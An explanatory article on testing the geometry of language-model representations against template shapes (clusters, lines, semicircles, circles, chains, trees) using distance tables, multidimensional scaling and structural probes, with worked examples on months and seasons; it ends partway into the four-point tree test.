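# Testing the geometry of learned representations against target shapes such as clusters, chains, circles and trees

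## What it means for a network's representations to have a shape

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces one list of numbers for every token, called a *representation* (also an activation, embedding or hidden state). Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have noticed that the representations of related items often fall into a recognisable arrangement. For example, the representations of calendar months lie around a circle, and those of historical years lie along a smooth curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) set out to explain both arrangements in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

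It is much harder to establish that a network's representations have a particular shape than to claim it from a picture. One way to test the claim is to write the proposed shape as a set of ideal distances between the items, do the same for rival shapes, and see which set best matches the distances between the network's representations of those items.

### From sentences to a cloud of points

When a transformer, the design behind current language models, processes the sentence "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", it keeps a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector and adds a result to it, so the vector at a given depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models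 (768 in GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early model) and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In GPT-2 Small, the 768 entries are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. The distance between two points in that space is calculated as it is on paper, by squaring the difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root.

The phrase "the representation of January" is therefore incomplete without a layer and a token position. The position matters because attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) can copy the month into the vector of a later word. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) read their models at every layer and at three positions: the last token of the date, the last token of the whole prompt, and the token of the model's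 answer. The representations may be arranged differently at each position.

One sentence, read at one place, gives one point. To get a shape, researchers write many sentences of the same form, vary the names, actions and dates, and collect the resulting points into a cloud. Each point has a *label*, the known value of whatever the researcher is studying. Tiblias and colleagues, for example, turn each date into a number between 0 (1 January) and 1 (31 December). The researcher chooses the label, so a sentence about 16 January could also be labelled "January" or "winter". In one variant of the date task from the same study, the dated sentences are followed by "The only person born in spring is", and the season seems the more natural label. Sentences with the same label still give different points because their other details differ, and many researchers average these points into a single point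 per label, the *centroid*.

### The distance table

Twelve months make 66 pairs, and a *distance table* lists the distance for each pair. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), who review its use in neuroscience in *Representational geometry*, call it a representational dissimilarity matrix. Because the table omits the individual coordinates, researchers can compare the tables of two brains, or of a brain and a computer model, entry by entry, even though the two have no neurons in common. They can also compare a measured table with one constructed to describe an ideal shape.

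The months, for example, could form a line, a ring, a set of clusters or a tree, and each shape defines the distance between two months differently. On a line from January to December, the distance is the number of steps from one month to the other. On a ring, it is the number of steps the shorter way round. If the clusters are the four seasons, with December, January and February as winter, months in the same season have no distance between them and all seasons are equally far apart. In a tree, the year divides into seasons and each season into months, and the distance is the number of branches on the path between the two months.

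| Pair | Line | Ring | Separate groups | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| February–March | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| January–December | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| January–July | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Each column has its own arbitrary units, so only the pattern within a column matters. The distance between January and December shows whether the year wraps around. February and March are neighbours on the line and the ring, but they fall in different seasons, so in the groups and the tree they are as far apart as January and July. Only 15 of the 66 pairs distinguish the line from the ring, because the two shapes agree on every pair up to six months apart.

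The four seasons are a smaller case that one can work through by hand, since they form only six pairs. Here each season is its own group, and the tree splits the year into a warm half (spring and summer) and a cold half (autumn and winter).

| Pair | Line | Ring | Separate groups | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter–spring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Spring–summer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer–autumn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
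| Autumn–winter | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Winter–summer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Spring–autumn | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

With so few items, the line and the ring differ only in the distance between autumn and winter. The result also depends on which season the line starts with, which is a matter of convention. A line starting with spring would have spring and winter at its ends, and a network that arranged the seasons in that order would fit that line perfectly but fit the line in the table badly.

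### Geometry and topology

A shape's *geometry* is its distances and angles. Its *topology* is what stays the same however much the shape is bent or stretched, such as the number of separate pieces and whether there are loops or forks. Squashing a ring of months into an oval changes many of the distances, but the months still follow one another around a closed loop. A line is one piece with two ends, even when bent into a horseshoe with January close to December. A ring is one piece with a loop, the four groups are four pieces, and a tree is one piece that forks and has no loops.

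Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, describe a simple way to go from geometry to topology. They choose a threshold, call two items neighbours if their distance falls below it, and discard the distances. If seasons one step apart are joined, the line column above gives a chain from winter to autumn and the ring column gives a closed loop of four. They justify this partly on practical grounds, since very small distances are mostly noise and, once a system can tell two items apart perfectly, moving them further apart hardly matters. They grant that this step may discard too much, as it does for the tree of months. Any threshold that joins months within a season, but not across seasons, gives the same four clumps for the tree as for the separate groups. The tree's forks don't appear because they lie at the points for "winter" or "the year", which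 are not among the twelve items. Only the distances show that the tree keeps December and January apart while the groups merge them.

How much geometry one can claim depends on what one counts as the same representation. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes, so one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Rotation preserves distances, but some other transformations do not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) ranks transformations by how much they preserve. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances and angles. Uniform scaling preserves angles and the ratios between distances. A general invertible linear map, which may stretch one direction more than another, preserves straight lines and the dimension of subspaces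 but not lengths or angles, so it can turn a circle into an ellipse. Someone who treats all such maps as mere changes of description can still say that the months form a closed loop, but not that they form a circle. Yao and colleagues hold that the choice of transformations is part of the claim itself. This seems right, since the same twelve points would make the claim true under one choice and meaningless under another.

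The centroids of the twelve months are, strictly, twelve separate points. They form a loop only when a researcher joins neighbours or draws a curve through them, and the stretch between January and February then comes from the drawing.

### Why a shape may occupy only a few directions

A ring needs two coordinates. If a representation has 768, the other 766 can hold other information, such as who performed an action, what part of speech comes next, or what kind of text it is. A *linear projection* can bring out the ring by making each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. A shadow on a wall is a projection of this sort from three dimensions to two. In symbols, z = Wx, where x is the list of 768 numbers, W is a table of weights with two rows and 768 columns, and z is a point on a plane.

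Distances in the full space can hide a ring that occupies only two of its directions. Suppose the twelve months are spaced evenly on a ring of radius 1, and the rest of the sentence places any two points a further 10 units apart in the remaining directions. Neighbouring months are then 0.52 apart on the ring and 10.01 apart in the full space, while opposite months are 2 apart on the ring and 10.20 apart in the full space. Opposite months are nearly four times as far apart as neighbours on the ring, but only two per cent farther apart in the full space, so a distance table made from the raw vectors would show all pairs of months as almost equally far apart.

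The idea that a concept occupies a few directions of a large space is old. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network stores each concept along a single direction, and that a whole representation is a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A ring contradicts the first claim because it needs more than one direction, but it is compatible with the second. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two claims in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* and disputed only the first. Chris Olah agreed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the second is the one most interpretability work needs.

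The most common way to choose the few directions is principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the cloud spreads out along them. But the widest spread may not come from the concept of interest. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the model Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. The first component mostly tracked the hour, and the circle of weekdays lay in the second and third, so a plot of the first two components would have shown the circle edge-on.

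A projection can also keep too few dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the circle of months also undulates along the third component, which a two-dimensional plot hides. Olah had warned against treating whatever falls outside a clean projection as noise, because a network may need those extra bends to keep neighbouring values far enough apart.

### Looking for a shape and testing one

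Most of these arrangements were first noticed in plots. A field could hardly start without such exploration, but a plot depends on choices made before anyone looks at it. Tiblias and colleagues ran several standard projection methods on the same representations of dates and got quite different pictures. One method sorted the dates into clusters with no order among them, another missed the relevant directions, and a third could find only straight-line structure. There was no common measure of which picture was closest to the original. Inspecting distance tables by eye has a similar weakness, since the blocks that stand out depend on the order of the rows. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call such inspection exploratory and add that theoretical conclusions need prior hypotheses and statistical inference.

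In a test, the researcher first states the shape as ideal distances between labels, then measures how far the representations depart from it, preferably on sentences that weren't used to choose the projection. The stated shape is most valuable when it comes from a source other than the vectors themselves. For the months, Karkada and colleagues derive a shape from the statistics of ordinary text, where how often two months appear near each other depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. They show mathematically that this regularity produces a closed loop before comparing the loop with any model. Tiblias and colleagues use a method between exploring and testing. They fix a list of shapes in advance, fit every shape on it to every set of representations, and use the scores to select the best fit. This compares the listed shapes fairly but can't show whether a shape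 missing from the list would fit better.

Such care is needed because analysis methods often produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found regions responsive to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A simple classifier could still use the model's representations of 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, to some extent, whether the review was favourable. A good score for a ring therefore means little until it is compared with the score for a line, a set of clusters or an untrained network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had already made specific, testable hypotheses its first recommendation.

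The shape of a representation matters in practice because people try to edit what models represent. Suppose one wants to shift a model from winter to summer by changing its representation in small steps. If the seasons lie on a line or a ring, there is a path through spring, though on a ring the straight route crosses the middle, where no season lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that with weekdays, the straight route made the model's answers jump between days that are not adjacent, while a route along the fitted curve took them through the days in order. If the seasons are instead four separate states, a point halfway between winter and spring may not represent anything, even when the four centroids form a perfect ring. Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekdays are like this,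 citing evidence that equal steps along the curve at an early layer change the model's behaviour very little near each day and abruptly in between.

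## Writing clusters, lines, chains and circles as distances

A *template* is a candidate shape written as a formula that takes the labels of two items and returns the ideal distance between them. Applying it to every pair of items produces a distance table. Tiblias and colleagues compare shapes using supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), which looks for a projection of the representations whose distances match the table. They use seven templates, grouped by topology. Four arrange the items from first to last without wrapping round, two arrange them in a loop, and one puts them in separate groups with no order. Their software offers several more shapes, including the chain.

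A shape's name can correspond to more than one distance formula. There are two common ways to measure distance around a circle, and one produces a table of distances that no set of points can match. A chain may allow almost any arrangement of points, although its name suggests something like a line.

### Lines and arcs

The line template sets the ideal distance between two items equal to δ, the absolute difference between their labels. If winter, spring, summer and autumn are labeled 0, 1, 2 and 3, the ideal distance from winter is 2 to summer and 3 to autumn.

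On a straight line, the items must be in the right order, and the distance between any two must equal the sum of the steps between them. For example, the distance from winter to summer must equal the distance from winter to spring plus the distance from spring to summer. Any bend at spring makes the direct distance shorter than that sum. A straight line needs one dimension, and its first and last items are the farthest apart, so the sequence cannot wrap round.

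The logarithmic line defines the distance between two items as the difference between the logarithms of their labels, which depends only on the ratio of the labels. One day is then as far from two days as one year is from two years, whereas on the plain line the second distance is 365 times the first. Tiblias and colleagues include this template because earlier work had found that language models compress numbers in roughly this way. The shape is still a straight line, but the items are spaced differently along it. Every label must be above zero because zero has no logarithm, so a date scale on which 1 January is 0 has to be shifted first.

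For the semicircle, one scales the labels to run from 0 to 1 and spreads them evenly along half of a circle with radius 1. The ideal distance between two points is the *chord*, the straight segment joining them, which has length 2 sin(πδ/2) for scaled labels that differ by δ. The two ends are 2 apart, and the midpoint is 1.41 from each end, compared with 1 if the points lay on a straight line between the ends. The seven shapes include the semicircle because earlier studies had found that representations of the years of the twentieth century form a U shape. A semicircle needs two dimensions but has the same topology as a straight line.

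A logarithmic semicircle replaces δ in this formula with the gap between logarithms, rescaled so that the largest gap is 1. The rescaling is necessary because the sine rises only up to a quarter turn, and beyond that point larger gaps can produce smaller or even negative distances. For example, the natural logarithms of one day and four years differ by 7.29, and without rescaling the formula gives a distance of −1.8.

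### Two ways round a circle

The circular template places labels between 0 and 1 around a full circle and again uses the chord as the distance. The ideal distance is 2 sin(πs), where s is the smaller of δ and 1 − δ, the shorter way round. *Defining a Custom Shape*, a guide to the SMDS software by UKP Lab, the group at the Technical University of Darmstadt where the method originated, implements this formula in three lines of code as its example of how to add a shape. The guide applies it to the labels 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which could stand for winter, spring and summer. Neighbouring seasons are 1.41 apart and opposite seasons are 2 apart. A circle needs two dimensions and has no ends, so no item is first or last.

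On this scale 0 and 1 are the same point, so labelling the first item 0 and the last item 1 merges them. This hardly matters for dates, where it merges 1 January with 31 December, but it matters a great deal for a handful of items. Labelling the four seasons 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, starting with winter, would put autumn and winter at the same point. The labels have to be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which leaves a quarter turn between autumn and winter.

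In the other circular template, distance is the number of steps around the circle. The ideal distance is the smaller of δ and M + 1 − δ, where M is the largest label. UKP Lab's *Available shapes* describes this template as a cycle graph, a ring of nodes each linked to the next, where distance is the number of links on the shortest route. With the seasons labelled 0 to 3, autumn and winter are 1 apart, because 4 − 3 = 1. The ring columns in the earlier tables of months and seasons also gave distances in steps.

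This formula also depends on the numbering, and works only with whole-number labels that start at 0. If January is 1 and December is 12, then M + 1 is 13 and the two months come out 2 apart instead of 1. If the labels run from 0 to 1, then M + 1 is 2 and δ is never larger than M + 1 − δ, so the formula always returns δ and describes a line instead of a circle.

Chord lengths and step counts around a circle rank pairs of points in the same order, but the ratios between distances differ. For twelve months, opposite months are six times as far apart as neighbours in steps and 3.9 times as far apart by chord length.

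### Clusters

The cluster template sets the distance between two labels to 0 if they are equal and to 1 if they differ, so every group is equally far from every other and the groups have no order. A network that represented the seasons as four tight, well-separated clusters but placed spring nearer to summer than to winter would not match the template exactly.

Tiblias and colleagues call this topology categorical and note that separate groups are not strictly a manifold, because they are not connected. The number of dimensions the groups need is less obvious than for lines and circles. Two groups fit on a line, and three fit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For four or more, a procedure that works for any table of distances is helpful.

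### From a distance table to positions

*Multidimensional scaling* (MDS) turns a table of distances, usually based on measurements, into coordinates. *Multidimensional Scaling* (Abdi, 2022) describes a study in which 26 wine experts smelled 18 wines in dark glasses that hid the colours, then sorted them into three groups. The distance between two wines was the number of experts who had put them in different groups. MDS turned these distances into a map whose first axis separated the reds from the rest and whose second separated the whites from the rosés. The two axes accounted for 45 per cent of the variation, so the map only approximated the distances.

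A template's distances are exact, so MDS can determine whether any set of points has those distances and, if so, how many dimensions the points need. Classical MDS, the oldest version, takes three steps, and the four seasons on the chord circle are a simple example.

The first step squares every distance. Neighbouring seasons are √2 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart, so the squares are 2 and 4.

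| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Summer | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The second step, *double-centring*, converts squared distances into *dot products*. The dot product of two points, a·b, is found by multiplying their coordinates axis by axis and adding the results. The squared distance between a and b is |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b, where |a| is the distance of a from the origin. Only the dot product is useful for finding positions, so the other two terms must be removed. Moving all the points together changes no distance, so the distance table doesn't determine where the origin is and, as Abdi explains, we can put it at the centre of the points. The average of the row for a is then |a|² plus a constant. Subtracting the row average and the column average from each entry, and adding back the average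 of the whole table, leaves −2a·b. Multiplying by −½ gives the dot product.

In the table above, every row, every column and the whole table average 2, so we subtract 2 from each entry and multiply by −½.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each season is at distance 1 from the centre because its product with itself is 1. Winter and summer have a product of −1, so they lie in opposite directions, and winter and spring have a product of 0, so they lie at right angles.

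The third step finds the axes. An *eigenvector* of a table is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the table, changes only by a single factor, the *eigenvalue*. One example is the list 1, 0, −1, 0, with one number per season. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1×1 + 0×0 + (−1)×(−1) + 0×0 = 2. The summer row gives −2, and the spring and autumn rows give 0. The result, 2, 0, −2, 0, is double the original list, so the eigenvalue is 2. The list 0, 1, 0, −1 also has eigenvalue 2. The other two eigenvalues are 0, and one of them is uninformative because centring always produces it.

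Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue gives one axis, and the eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates along that axis. The first axis therefore separates winter from summer and the second separates spring from autumn, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points are the corners of a square with sides of √2 and diagonals of 2, as the template required.

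The same three steps work for the other complete templates. The table below lists the distance from winter to each later season, then the eigenvalues, omitting the automatic zero. The semicircle labels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| Template | To spring | To summer | To autumn | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Semicircle | 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 2.5, 0.75, 0 |
| Circle by chord | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 2, 2, 0 |
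| Cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Circle by steps | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, 2, −1 |

The number of positive eigenvalues is the number of dimensions needed to represent the shape, and their sizes show how much of its spread lies along each axis. The line has one positive eigenvalue and the semicircle has two, but the semicircle's first accounts for 77 per cent of the total. Projected onto that first axis, the semicircle becomes a line with its ends slightly compressed.

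The cluster template has three equal eigenvalues. Its four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which are all the same distance apart. Treating twelve months as twelve clusters would give eleven eigenvalues of 0.5. In general, k equidistant groups need k − 1 dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues project onto three dimensions throughout because, they say, a cluster template needs three, and they report similar results with more. Three dimensions are enough for four groups but too few for twelve, and far too few if every date in the year counts as a group. In that case, even a network whose dates were all perfectly equidistant could not match the template after projection.

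For the seasons, the circle template with chord distances and the cluster template differ only in how far apart opposite seasons are. The seasons form a square on the circle, so opposite seasons are 1.41 times as far apart as neighbours, while in the cluster template all seasons are equally far apart. Lifting winter and summer out of the square's plane while keeping its sides the same length shortens both diagonals. When the diagonals are as short as the sides, the seasons are equally far apart, as in the cluster template.

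### A circle that no points can form

The last row of the table contains a negative eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates along an axis, and the squares of real numbers cannot add up to −1, so the axis for this eigenvalue cannot exist.

The step counts between the four seasons cannot all be straight-line distances between points. Winter and summer are 2 steps apart and spring is 1 step from each, so spring must lie exactly halfway between them. Autumn is also 1 step from each, so it must lie at the same point, but spring and autumn are supposed to be 2 steps apart. The argument holds in any number of dimensions and extends to every ring of four or more evenly spaced items. Each item would have to lie midway between its two neighbours, which would put them all in order along a straight line, so the last item could not be next to the first.

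The two positive eigenvalues correspond to the same square as before, with neighbours √2 apart and opposites 2 apart. The step template has the same distance between opposites but puts neighbours 1 apart, so the third axis would have to shorten the sides of the square without changing its diagonals. A real axis cannot shorten a distance, because it adds another square to the sum, so the shortening appears as a negative eigenvalue.

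A template is *realizable* if points in ordinary flat space can have all its distances at once. By the classical MDS test, a complete table is realizable exactly when it has no negative eigenvalues. Being a proper distance isn't enough. Abdi lists four conditions for a proper distance: no distance is negative, an item is at distance 0 from itself, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route. The step circle meets all four but isn't realizable. The 0-or-1 rule of the cluster template, which Abdi uses to show how easy the conditions are to meet, is also realizable.

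Researchers who want coordinates from the step circle anyway can discard the negative axis. For the four seasons this leaves the square, so the step template becomes the chord template. With twelve months the discrepancy is proportionally smaller but more complicated. The two largest eigenvalues are both 44.8, and the two most negative are both −12. The two leading axes give a regular twelve-sided figure with neighbours 1.41 apart instead of 1, and opposites 5.46 apart instead of 6. Four smaller positive eigenvalues remain, so a projection onto three dimensions can include a ripple that is not part of a flat circle.

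SMDS measures straight-line distances between projected points, so the chord is the right formula for a circle. Counting steps is a valid way to measure distance around the ring, but a template that uses it will have some error even when the representations form a perfect circle.

The same choice arises on a globe, where one can measure the distance between two cities through the Earth or along its surface. Tiblias and colleagues used latitude and longitude to build both kinds of template for a set of prompts about cities. The straight-line version fitted better in all three models, as one might expect, since no flat space can reproduce the surface distances between cities spread over the whole world.

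### Chains

The chain is the least constrained of the templates. *Available shapes* describes it as "for linear sequences of discrete nodes", which would also describe the line. The package description, UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, shows the difference by giving the chain as its example of a shape with undefined distances. For such shapes, the software falls back on a general-purpose numerical solver.

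This kind of solver is necessary because classical MDS cannot handle missing distances. Its double-centring step needs the average of every row, and a row with missing entries has no proper average. Other forms of MDS avoid the problem by moving the points to minimise the total error. In *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022) give this error as a weighted sum, over all pairs of points, of the squared difference between the required and actual distances. Their software gives a missing distance a weight of 0, so the distance between those two points does not affect the error.

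Neither UKP Lab page specifies which of the chain's distances are defined. The natural reading is that neighbours are one step apart and all other distances are undefined. On that reading, a chain of seasons sets the winter–spring, spring–summer and summer–autumn distances to 1 and leaves the other three undefined, and a chain of months defines 11 of 66 distances.

Such a chain has links of fixed length that turn freely at the joints, so many arrangements of the four seasons have an error of exactly zero. The seasons can form a straight line with autumn 3 from winter, zigzag, or curl until autumn touches winter. They can stand at the corners of a square, which is the closest four points can come to showing a circle. They can also fold flat, with winter and summer at one point and spring and autumn at another. The tetrahedron of the cluster template also has zero error, because if every pair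 of seasons is 1 apart then the neighbours are too.

A chain therefore rules out only uneven steps between neighbours. The line template also requires the ends to be as far apart as the links permit, which keeps it straight. A perfect fit to a chain is weak evidence because it shows only that consecutive items are evenly spaced. The items could form a line, a ring or four separate groups. The fit also doesn't determine the number of dimensions, since a longer chain can coil through as many as the projection allows.

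All of this depends on which pairs the software fixes, which is undocumented. If it also fixed pairs two steps apart, at a distance of 2, spring would have to lie midway between winter and summer, and summer midway between spring and autumn. The chain would then be as rigid as the line. Anyone who reports that a chain fitted best should state which pairs the software fixed.

### What ranks cannot distinguish

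So far, an ideal distance of 2 has meant twice as far as a distance of 1. Some methods use only the order of the distances. As Abdi describes it, the goal of *non-metric* MDS is to place points on a map so that the distances between them have the same order, from closest pair to farthest, as the distances in the table. Comparing two distance tables by rank correlation also ignores how much larger one distance is than another.

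Ranks are useful when the scale of the measured distances is uncertain, but they cannot distinguish templates that put the distances in the same order. The line and the semicircle are one such pair. The semicircle distance is 2 sin(πδ/2), which always increases as δ grows from 0 to 1 because the angle never exceeds a quarter turn. Whenever one pair of items is farther apart than another on the line, it is therefore also farther apart on the semicircle. For the seasons, the line distances are 1, 2 and 3 and the semicircle distances are 1, 1.73 and 2, which have the same order. A method that uses only ranks throughout must give the two templates the same score, whatever the data. The same is true of the circle by chord and the circle by steps.

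The logarithmic line is different, because changing the spacing along a line can change the order of the distances. For durations of one, two and four days, the gap from two to four is larger than the gap from one to two on the plain line, but the two gaps are equal on the logarithmic line.

Ranks are also much easier to reproduce than distances. Mair and colleagues fitted the same small data set, based on correlations between eight items of an intelligence test, under several sets of rules. The error on their scale was 0.227 when the map had to reproduce the distances up to a change of unit, and 0.015 when it had to reproduce only their order. Mair and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of the rules. A researcher has to keep the distances themselves to tell a straight line from a bent one.

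In the table of templates below, δ is the gap between two labels, k is the number of different labels, and M is the largest label. The last column gives the number of dimensions needed for an exact fit.

| Template | Ideal distance | Topology | Rules out | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | k separate pieces | Any order or unequal closeness among groups | k − 1 |
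| Line | δ | One piece with two ends | Bending and wrapping round | 1 |
| Logarithmic line | Gap between the logarithms of the labels | One piece with two ends | Bending; different distances for equal ratios | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2), labels from 0 to 1 | One piece with two ends | A straight run; ends that meet | 2 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | The same, with the gap between rescaled logarithms for δ | One piece with two ends | A straight run; ends that meet | 2 |
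| Circle by chord | 2 sin(πs), with s the smaller of δ and 1 − δ | One loop | A first or last item | 2 |
| Circle by steps | The smaller of δ and M + 1 − δ, whole-number labels from 0 | One loop | A first or last item | Not realizable for four or more items |
| Chain (if only neighbours are fixed) | 1 between neighbours, otherwise undefined | A sequence of links, whose points may still close into a loop | Uneven steps between neighbours | 1 or more |

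## Writing a hierarchy as distances

A hierarchy sorts items into groups and those groups into larger ones. For example, dolphins are cetaceans, cetaceans are mammals, and mammals are animals. None of the seven templates that Tiblias and colleagues compare is a hierarchy, though their software also offers a tree. Researchers have written trees as distances in several ways, which differ in how much farther apart they place distantly related items than closely related ones, and in whether the groups have positions of their own.

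### Counting steps on a tree

The simplest rule is to count the branches between two items, as in the tree columns of the earlier tables. In the tree that splits the seasons into a cold half and a warm half, siblings such as autumn and winter are 2 steps apart, and cousins such as winter and spring are 4 apart. Classical MDS gives this table the eigenvalues 14, 2 and 2. All three are positive, so the template is realizable in three dimensions. The four points form a stretched tetrahedron. Its largest axis separates the cold seasons from the warm ones, and each of the other two separates one pair of siblings.

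Because the seasons all lie at the same depth in the tree, the two largest distances among any three of them are equal. For example, the distances among winter, autumn and spring are 2, 4 and 4. A distance table with this property is *ultrametric*, and points in flat space can always reproduce it.

When leaves are at different depths, flat space may not be able to reproduce the distances between them exactly. Suppose three branches of seven steps each and a fourth branch of one step all start at the same fork. The ends of the long branches are 14 apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. The end of the short branch should be 8 from each corner, but every point in flat space is at least 8.08 from one of the corners.

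If the groups get positions as well as the leaves, flat space can't exactly hold any tree that forks. The node for the cold half is one step from winter, autumn and the node for the year, and those three are two steps from one another. The cold half would therefore have to lie midway between winter and autumn, and also midway between winter and the year. As with the step circle, this forces two different items, here autumn and the year, onto one point. For all seven nodes of the seasons tree, classical MDS gives two negative eigenvalues, −0.2 and −0.9, against positive ones of 16.2, 2 and 2, so the fit is still close for a tree this small.

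### Making the squared distance count the steps

The difficulty disappears if the number of steps equals the *squared* distance. If the year is at the origin and each of the six branches has its own axis, winter is 1 along the cold half's axis and 1 along its own. The path from winter to spring crosses four branches, each a move of length 1 at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the number of steps. The same method works for every pair of nodes in any tree, but it needs one dimension per branch.

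Siblings are now 1.41 apart and cousins 2 apart, so the ratio of cousin distance to sibling distance is 1.41 instead of 2. The four leaves have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 1, so the split between the cold and warm halves is less dominant than before.

The construction also explains why ultrametric tables are always realizable. Squaring the distances in an ultrametric table keeps the two largest in each triple equal, so the squares are also path lengths on a tree, with different branch lengths. For the seasons, the squares are 4 and 16, which are the path lengths on a tree with branches of length 6 to each half of the year and length 2 from there to each season. Each branch can then have its own axis.

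*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) calls this arrangement a Pythagorean embedding and points out that it fits inside a unit cube. Every coordinate is 0 or 1, so each node lies at a corner. A tree with three branches fits in an ordinary cube, and larger trees need higher-dimensional cubes.

### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) applied the squared rule to grammar. A dependency tree joins each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Anna took the bus yesterday", "took" has branches to "Anna", "bus" and "yesterday", and "bus" has one to "the". Every node, including the one where the tree forks, is a word with its own representation, so unsquared distances could not match the path lengths.

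Hewitt and Manning's probe applies a linear projection B to each word's representation h. The predicted number of steps between words u and v is the squared distance between their projections, ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖². Training adjusts B to minimize the absolute difference between these predictions and the true path lengths. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) stresses that a single B has to do this for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning used 64 dimensions, which is enough to represent a tree of up to 65 words exactly.

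Researchers turn the predictions back into a tree by connecting all the words with the smallest possible total distance, which gives the *minimum spanning tree*. They then count how many of its branches appear in the tree that human annotators drew. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) shows that exact path lengths and an undirected tree determine each other, and that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree. A perfect score on branches therefore doesn't show that squared distances equal the number of steps between words, because any change to the distances that kept them in the same order would give the same score.

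Distances alone also don't show which word in a linked pair depends on the other. To find this, Hewitt and Manning fitted a separate map in which the squared length of a word's projected vector gives its depth in the tree, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains. Neither map gives the type of a relation, such as subject or object. The *polar probe* from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the method to predict both type and direction.

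Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for ELMo and BERT, two early language models, but not for their baselines. They took this as evidence that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the models' vectors. This evidence depends heavily on the baselines, because the probe learns B from the trees it is meant to detect, and B has 49,152 adjustable weights when the representations have 768 numbers.

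*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* plotted BERT's projected vectors for the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" beside three artificial arrangements: an exact Pythagorean tree, a tree whose branches point in random directions, and a completely random set of points. BERT's plot resembled both trees, though the comparison was made by eye on flattened plots. The tree with random branches is a useful reference because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their cosines (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones) typically lie within about 1/√n of zero in n dimensions, which is 0.125 for n = 64. A network could therefore come close to the Pythagorean arrangement without setting the directions of its branches precisely.

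Recent papers still use the design to study large language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) both train a separate 64-dimensional map at every layer. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the structural probe and its polar extension.

### The four-point test

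One can check whether a distance table comes from a tree without knowing the tree or placing any points. Any four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. If the distances are path lengths on a tree, the two largest of the three sums are equal.

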